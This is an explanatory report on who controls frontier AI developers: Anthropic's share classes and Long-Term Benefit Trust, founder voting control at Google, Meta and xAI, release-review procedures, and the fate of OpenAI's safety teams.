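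Class N shares, which carry no votes, keep Anthropic's suppliers out of its elections. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares in the private sale, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all received Class N. If one of them sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes. Such sales would not reduce the founders' majority, because they would only divide the 49.9% among more holders. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, also in Class N shares, into a fund for its public benefit work.

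The Class F share separates control from ownership almost completely. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and doing so would not reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the share. Public investors decide a vote only when the founders cannot reach that majority, because the share's votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a shareholder proposal, the founders' share also splits 60–40 and the proposal passes.

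Class T has no expiry date and gives the Trust no say in other shareholder votes. Rijo reports that Class E gives employees votes but no additional money, and that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

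### If the Trust and the founders disagree

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to release a new model and the trustees think its safeguards are inadequate. The trustees cannot vote on the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can tell the board what they think, but they depend on the directors to act on it.

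On paper, the Trust's side wins a straightforward dispute. If the four directors the Trust elected vote against the release and the three the founders elected vote for it, the board blocks it 4–3. Neither the founders, with their 50.1%, nor public investors can remove any of the four, because only the Trust votes on those seats.

Suppose one of the Trust's four directors sides with management, and the board approves the release 4–3. The director doesn't have to follow the trustees' wishes, because directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement. But the Trust can remove the director and elect a replacement, and if that person agrees with the trustees, the next vote goes 4–3 the other way.

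However, the Trust cannot always choose or remove the director in one designated seat on its own. If the nominating committee contests the Trust's choice or a removal, it can reportedly refer the matter to an employee vote. Zinner's account of the final prospectus confirms that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (2026) describes the Trust's authority over its seats as "subject to specified procedures". If the disloyal director holds this seat and employees vote to keep them, the founders' side wins 4–3, and the Trust can do little about it.

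The Trust therefore has three secure seats, as do the founders, and employees may decide who gets the seventh. Mowshowitz similarly writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders would also have some influence over whether employees get to vote, because Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. That committee can also challenge the Trust's choices. Only a controlled company may put an executive on it, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is one because of the Trust's power over the board.

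The founders might not need to get their own candidate into the designated seat. If employees rejected the Trust's nominee and the seat stayed empty, the board could split 3–3. The chief executive would then decide, if the old tie-breaking rule still applied after the listing.

How employees would vote is hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they could side with trustees who had a good case. But at OpenAI in November 2023, almost all the staff supported the chief executive against a board that had barely explained itself. Anthropic's employees also work for one side of the dispute and own stock that could lose value in a long fight. If the Trust wants their support, it will probably have to explain its reasons to them in detail and perhaps share confidential facts about a model.

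### What the Trust is known to have done

The Trust exercises power most clearly by appointing directors, because they can vote on matters that trustees cannot. Two of its appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, and Hastings was the lead independent director. If the Trust has changed how Anthropic treats a risky model, it has most likely done so through these directors.

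Anthropic also briefs the trustees and must notify them before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. As loops reads the pre-listing charter, the Trust gets notice but no veto, and is left to act through its directors. Advance notice is still useful, because trustees can do little about a sale they learn of afterwards. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, instead describes the Trust as able to block important decisions.

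The Trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly makes up for the trustees' limited expertise. Anthropic writes the reports, so reviewers it did not choose alone can find mistakes or omissions that the trustees would miss. But a review does not suspend a release, so customers could be using a model for weeks before the reviewers finish. The Trust can veto only Risk Reports that rely heavily on the argument about similar risks from other developers' models.

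The Trust reportedly also advised Anthropic on Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that the company at first gave only to a limited group of organisations. This is the best-known case of the trustees taking part in a decision about a particular model, but it is weak evidence of their power. Management had its own strong reasons to limit access, including the harm attackers could do with the model and the blame that would follow. Advice to be careful would show influence if management had planned a wider release and changed its mind, but nothing on the public record shows this.

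The public has seen little of the trustees' views. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress towards its mission, ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. A document that management publishes is an odd place for open disagreement, but the commentary gives the trustees an annual opportunity to criticise the company by name.

### Could the Trust be powerless?

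*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, made the main case against the Trust when it had few board seats. Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust, and its own descriptions suggested that shareholders could overrule the trustees, change their powers or abolish the Trust. Supporters therefore could not show that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

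The complaint about secrecy was justified for three years. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. Rijo reports that on 26 October the company filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, so outsiders can now read their terms. Anthropic could have published them at any time but did so only when it was about to sell shares to the public.

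Shareholders' power to remove the Trust is a more serious problem. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It defended this as a failsafe for an untested design and promised that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats. The threshold is reportedly 85%. An academic paper comparing the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in Fortune (2026), treats this power as a key difference between the two and rates Anthropic's structure as better. There is a reasonable argument for a failsafe, since trustees who choose their own successors could become negligent or pursue their own aims, and nobody could otherwise replace them.

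An 85% threshold also gives a veto to anyone with more than 15% of the relevant votes, so who holds a veto depends on which votes count. If the founders' special share counts, investors cannot abolish the Trust without the founders, who hold 50.1%. The founders would need another 34.9% of the total, or about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9). If the vote counts all shares with a claim on profits, Amazon and Google could block abolition with their combined 28%, but neither could alone.

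Outside investors currently have little to gain from abolishing the Trust. The founders' share elects every director the Trust does not elect, so removing the Trust would probably let the founders elect all seven. The founders would benefit most, but they would need many other shareholders to agree. The failsafe is therefore a weaker threat to the Trust than it first appears, at least while the founders remain.

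The same AI Lab Watch post raises a simpler version of the objection, which the published agreement cannot answer. It warns that legal powers and actual power can differ, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI as the example. There is no known case of the Trust making Anthropic's founders do something they opposed. The Trust could still be strong and have had no reason for conflict, since the founders may agree with the trustees on most things. But a board seat stayed empty for months, which suggests that the trustees have not been preparing for a conflict either.

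### When the founders leave

The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. Until then, the share stays at 50.1% even as founders leave and fewer people control it. With three founders left, any two could decide how to vote it.

Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board will also split into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL reports. Companies once commonly used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win several annual elections to replace most directors. At Anthropic, a buyer with every Class A vote could fill only three of the seven seats while the Trust exists.

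Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would certainly be the largest single power, but "run" may be too strong. Trustees would still be part-time appointees without authority over strategy, and a new chief executive would manage the company and decide most of what they hear. The failsafe would also become more dangerous to the trustees, because investors who removed the Trust at that point would gain control of the whole board themselves rather than hand it to the founders. Anthropic has also provided for the loss of the Class T share. Directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but no independent body would choose them.

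Investors can gain influence sooner through contracts. Rijo reports that the October exhibits show Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted. After Google bought shares in November, $10 billion of this funding was still to come. Anthropic also had about $70.7 billion in payments due in the year after September 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Zinner points out that such contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

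The $117 billion from the share sale exceeds the payments due in the first year, so Anthropic should be able to afford to delay a release for a while. Later, a long delay could reduce revenue just when Anthropic needs more money for computing power. A supplier with no vote could then tell the board what a refusal would cost, and the Trust's directors would have to take that seriously.

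## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: control by a parent company or founder

At the companies that own Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI, founders hold shares that carry ten votes each, and those votes decide who sits on the board. No trust or nonprofit chooses directors. Safety staff and committees can advise, and sometimes approve decisions, but they work for managers who answer to the board.

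| Developer | Who controls the board | Share of votes | When do the extra votes disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Google's parent company, Alphabet | 52.7% between them (June 2026) | When they sell the shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2026) | On sale and most other transfers |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 82.4% (SpaceX's forecast in June 2026 for after its listing) | On sale and most other transfers |

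### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. In *Google DeepMind* (April 2023), Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis announced the laboratory's merger with Google's other main AI team. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page, Brin, Pichai and seven people the company classes as independent as the ten board candidates. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so each needs the support of the other or of many outside shareholders.

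In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he had long discussed a new role with Hassabis, who would chair DeepMind, become Alphabet's chief scientist and keep advising on models. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, instead places the change in the context of delayed models and a string of departures. On either account, Alphabet could replace the laboratory's head without asking anyone outside the company.

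DeepMind's safety councils are also internal. In 2025 the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, another co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks. Under DeepMind's framework of February 2025, these councils or similar Google bodies approve the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. The councils therefore have more than a right to comment, but their members are employees, and management can overrule or replace them.

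DeepMind's founders had wanted stronger limits on Google's control. When they sold the company, they secured a promise of an ethics board, but Google never named its members. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff in April. The founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company and it depended on its parent's money. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that the parent waived £1.1 billion of debt. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, set up their governance structures before they took most of their outside investment.

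On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on ethics, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council. The council would have had no power to block a product, and its quick end shows how easily a company can close a body that exists only at the company's discretion.

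Staff have had more success than advisers, though not consistently. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but they won no similar concession, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its AI principles. Maven was a small contract, and staff pressure seems to work best when the company has little to lose by agreeing, which limits its value as a check on the release of a major model.

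### Meta

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and chairman, can outvote all its other shareholders. At the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, shares with ten votes each, nearly all of them his, accounted for about 3.4 billion of the 5.2 billion votes present, or 66%, according to Meta's filing. Outside investors proposed one vote per share, a report on the risks of AI data use and a link between executives' pay and child safety, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary*. All the outside proposals failed, Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports. The Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic congregation that invests in Meta, noted after one annual meeting that several defeated proposals had won a large majority of the votes Zuckerberg did not control.

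Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, "senior-level decision-makers" would judge a model's risk with input from researchers inside and outside the company. Meta would stop development if they judged the risk critical, or keep the model internal until safeguards reduced the risk if they judged it high. The framework gave no independent body a vote, and Zuckerberg can overrule any executive who takes part.

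Mark Zuckerberg has accepted a binding outside decision-maker before. Since 2020, Meta's Oversight Board, funded by a separate trust, has ruled on individual posts, and the company has promised to follow those rulings. But the board can't issue binding rulings on company policy or AI models. When Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, the board could only criticise the decision afterwards.

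### xAI

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that at the trial two years later he testified that the people building advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit. Dropping the status probably changed little in practice, since Musk controlled the company either way.

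xAI took over the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The unit now goes by SpaceXAI, and Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI, reports Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*. The board responsible for it therefore also oversees rockets and satellites.

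SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus of 3 June 2026, sets out Musk's control of the company. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight. Musk was to hold 91.6% of that class and 82.4% of all votes, so he could choose the other three as well. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Investors who wrote to SpaceX before the listing pointed out that he can therefore be fired only if he votes for his own removal, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX classes five of its directors as independent, but all five need his votes to keep their seats.

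Suing is not much easier. A shareholder who wants to sue directors on the company's behalf must hold, alone or with others, 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the planned offer price. The same threshold applies to most shareholder proposals, and anyone making one must also solicit the holders of 67% of the votes.

SpaceX treats harm from Grok, its AI model, largely as a legal and reputational problem in the prospectus's risk section. It acknowledges that the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including exploitative images, and warns investors that new laws could force it to restrict such features. It planned two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, neither with a stated responsibility for AI safety. WIRED reported that critics sent SpaceX a letter asking it to publish a safety and governance plan if it keeps developing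 frontier models.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim had worried that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction (凤凰网科技, *SpaceX上市前被起诉*, 2026). New Mexico has since sued Musk and his companies over sexual images of children, and also alleges that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim. If they are true, xAI's staff saw the problems but had nobody above management to report them to.

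### Chinese developers

Less is public about who decides at China's leading developers, but founders and managers appear to have the final say there too, within limits that the state sets. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, financed it through his hedge fund and, according to company records from early 2025, controlled it. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board. The government's role is more direct than in the United States. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules give officials a say over public release, mainly to control content, but leave it largely unclear who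 could stop a dangerous model during training.

### Does secure control make a founder more careful?

The argument for founder control is that a founder with most of the votes can delay a profitable model out of caution for as long as the company can afford it. An ordinary chief executive who did the same might face opposition from shareholders and the board.

Zuckerberg has used this power to resist investor pressure. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital publicly urged him to limit spending on virtual reality and related projects to $5 billion a year. He refused, and the division responsible for them lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. Few chief executives without a majority of the votes would have kept their jobs after that. The episode shows that a founder can accept large losses, but Zuckerberg accepted them for a product he believed in, so it isn't evidence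 of whether he would do the same for safety.

The votes held by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, protected its managers from investors, but not from the fear of losing customers to a rival. Before 2023, Google kept its conversational AI models away from the general public, partly because it feared damage to its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within ten weeks Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Members of the team that reviewed Bard's risks thought it was not ready. Their manager, Jen Gennai, later said she had referred the matter to senior leaders, who approved a limited release.

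Musk's record also suggests that a founder whom nobody can dismiss may still badly want to win. In March 2023 he set up xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In November 2026 he reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). The clearest example of a company with founder control delaying to its own disadvantage is Anthropic's pause of November 2026, but its founders share power with a trust.

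The case against founder control is that nobody inside the company can correct a founder who makes a mistake. In 2020 Zuckerberg rejected a staff proposal to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to documents that American states later used in lawsuits. He thought the evidence of harm was too weak. New Mexico's attorney general alleged in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had also approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta replied that the state had quoted its documents selectively, but it suspended teenagers' access to the companions that month.

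Something similar happened at xAI around the start of 2026, when users had Grok produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk's control meant the company could change course quickly once he agreed, but the known pressure to do so came from governments and the public.

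These cases probably make founders look worse than they are, because lawsuits mostly expose the warnings a founder rejected. Still, the argument for founder control needs at least one clear case of a founder using secure voting control to make a costly safety decision that investors opposed, and there is not yet one at Google, Meta or xAI.

### How this control could end or weaken

Succession is the most certain change, although its timing is unknown. At SpaceX, Class B shares usually lose their extra votes when their owner sells them, but the class keeps its five board seats as long as a single Class B share exists. If Musk sold all of his, the owners of the other 8.4% of the class would choose most of the board. Some transfers within a family are exempt, so his heirs might keep the extra votes instead. Peers discusses succession at Google in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*.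 A successor to Pichai would change who manages DeepMind but leave Page and Brin's votes as they are.

Extra voting rights could also expire on a fixed date. Shareholders at both companies have proposed phasing them out within seven years, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. In June 2026 the proposal won 31% of the vote at Alphabet and, by one estimate, 96% of the votes that insiders did not hold. It still failed, and will keep failing until the founders support it or a law requires the change.

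Employees can organise without the founders' permission. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly over military work. A union could protect people who refuse a task or report a danger. To affect a model release, it would probably need the support of the few researchers whom the company cannot easily replace, who already have influence because rivals offer them jobs.

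A board committee on AI safety is a more modest possibility, and both Alphabet and Meta have created committees under legal pressure. Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 under a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its conduct towards competitors. The committee's members, all independent directors, oversee legal and operational risks in general. Alphabet's board still opposed a shareholder proposal on its oversight of AI, which Boardroom Alpha lists on the 2026 ballot. At SpaceX, the 3% rule would make a lawsuit like the one against Alphabet very hard to bring.

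In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled with the Federal Trade Commission after the data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal details of tens of millions of users. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove on his own, and Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying. In 2023 the commission alleged that Meta had not fully complied, which Meta disputed. After a serious AI incident, a regulator could demand a similar committee for AI that could also stop a release.

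## Who can stop a model release, and what has happened to safety teams

There is no public record of a body independent of management blocking a frontier model outright. The record includes delays, models that management held back, and at least one launch before the required safety review. Most of the detail concerns OpenAI, largely because its directors and former employees had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit. A longer list of problems at OpenAI therefore doesn't show that its competitors are more careful.

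### How a model reaches release, and how it can avoid review

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model and writes the assessment? | Safety staff | In-house experts | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who makes a recommendation? | Safety Advisory Group | No separate group, but colleagues comment on the draft | No group named in the published framework |
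| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The SSC and the board | The board, and in one special case the Trust | Google's management and Alphabet's board |

OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a capability threshold. If the results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper study, for example by outside specialists or in a biology laboratory.

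One way to avoid the group's review is to argue that a model doesn't need one. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but an incremental update or a smaller copy of an existing model is generally covered only if its capabilities have grown significantly and unexpectedly. The group rules on unclear cases, but only if somebody brings them to it. The chief executive can also openly decide without the group.

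The SSC could miss a problem because it depends on management for information. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it said that company leaders would brief members on the safety evaluations for major releases, as Peters reported in The Verge. Under the 2025 framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes", which is less than a right to see every recommendation before launch. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they may notice if management has overruled it.

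The group's role also has a weak legal footing. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, leaves out the group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. But if the group appears only in that voluntary document, OpenAI could probably reduce the group's role without breaking the rules that regulators enforce.

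When Anthropic releases a model between its regular Risk Reports, it promises a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer both approves deployments and interprets the policy, so the same executive can influence whether a model needs a new analysis and whether that analysis is good enough. In 2024 the post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but has as much reason as the chief executive to want the company to succeed.

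The officer's power of interpretation also affects the board, because the board and the Trust get a veto only when the argument about other developers' models plays a major role, and somebody has to judge what counts as "major". An outside review becomes compulsory if Anthropic withholds important information about a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls this a very high bar. The review requirement may matter sooner than that suggests, because the definition of "highly capable" uses the automated-research threshold that Anthropic told investors in November it had met.

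Anthropic makes it fairly hard to hide a poor assessment from its staff. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and anyone can anonymously report a breach of the policy. The board gets a quarterly update on these complaints, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go directly to a director.

Less is publicly known about who makes release decisions at Google DeepMind than at the other developers. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. If the model reaches one, they prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function" must agree before an external release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan,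 2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the 2026 update to the framework an improvement because it tracks some risks earlier and raises the security standard. Both changes are useful, but the new governance section is a single paragraph that names no committee. The February 2025 version at least gave DeepMind's safety councils as examples, so outsiders now know less about who can refuse a release than they did a year earlier.

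Google DeepMind's procedure also has exceptions. A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, can go ahead without the assessment if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

### Releases delayed, releases blocked and reviews skipped

The best evidence that an oversight body has held up a release is Zico Kolter's testimony of May 2026, which Lopatto and Field covered for The Verge. Kolter said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested two delays and that its requests for information or more data had caused others, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Nobody has publicly disputed this, but it remains unknown which models were delayed, when, or for how long. OpenAI released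 more than a dozen models between the committee becoming independent in September 2024 and Kolter's testimony, so formal delays were the exception.

The two delays are moderate evidence that the committee has influence. A chief executive who considered it purely advisory might still accept a week's delay to avoid an argument, but would be less likely to accept one that let a competitor launch first. In Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee can "request delays of model releases" until certain safeguards are in place. No public case has yet tested whether it can insist on a delay when management refuses.

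Managers have also held models back themselves. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. This might be one of Kolter's two delays rather than a third. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly to avoid speeding up competition. Google also kept its chatbots private until ChatGPT appeared.

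Governments can delay a release too. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that in 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. The request is evidence of state influence, but not of strong internal oversight.

The clearest case of a skipped review was in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, had reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

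Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described the episode again at the Musk trial. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's procedure offered little protection because a partner, which already had the model, launched the test. Anthropic now asks its Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against its safety policy.

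Accounts conflict over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model needed to go before the Deployment Safety Board. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had not told Altman this. Altman has denied deceiving anyone. In Hagey's account, Murati caught the problem by asking, so the account alleges an attempt to avoid review but does not establish that the model skipped it.

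Hagey also reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety panel had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. At the trial, Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto. A board with the legal power to stop a release may therefore learn of it too late to use that power.

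Some reviews took place but may have been inadequate. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires for a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The requirement contains no such condition, although the risk description beside it mentions long autonomous action. The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading, but OpenAI normally decides how to interpret its framework when it releases a model.

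Other developers have had lapses too. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days past its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March 2025, though it said it had tested the model first. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report and published one in August. Late publication doesn't prove a company skipped its tests, but it means outsiders can't check until customers are already using the model.

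| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body delayed a release | Two formal delays and an unknown number of informal ones | No known case | No known case |
| Management held a model back | Open-weight model (2025) | Early Claude (2022), new models (2026) | Chatbots before 2023 |
| Oversight body blocked a release for good | No known case | No known case | No known case |
| Launch before a required review | GPT-4 in Bing (2022), with a disputed attempt for GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | No known case, but some late tests | No known case |

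The empty cells for Anthropic and Google are weak evidence, because neither company has had its directors questioned in public about individual releases.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Release procedures depend on people who can find problems and are willing to argue about them. At OpenAI, many of the teams these people worked on have not lasted long.

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that management had repeatedly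 turned down the team's requests and never gave it the promised share.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it acquired later. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year (20 ÷ 3) and 2% after two (20 ÷ 9).

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI dispersed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but also that he wanted more freedom to publish. Campbell, another member, also left that year. She testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had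 called her as a witness, so they presumably expected her testimony to help his case.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission to employees and the public. It had six or seven members. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved them to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganisation.

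The Preparedness team is more important for releases, because it does much of the work behind the framework. OpenAI formed it in October 2023 under the computer scientist Aleksander Madry and moved him to other research in July 2024. His successor later moved to other work too. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, TechCrunch reported.

Three months later Kolter still listed Preparedness among OpenAI's safety groups, alongside teams for safety systems, alignment, model policy and investigations. He said about 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, and that other teams had continued some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

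In July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI gave its preparedness team's work to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the description of this change as a streamlining. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. It told Constantin that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work, as Constantin points out, but they differ on whether the arrangement still counts as a team.

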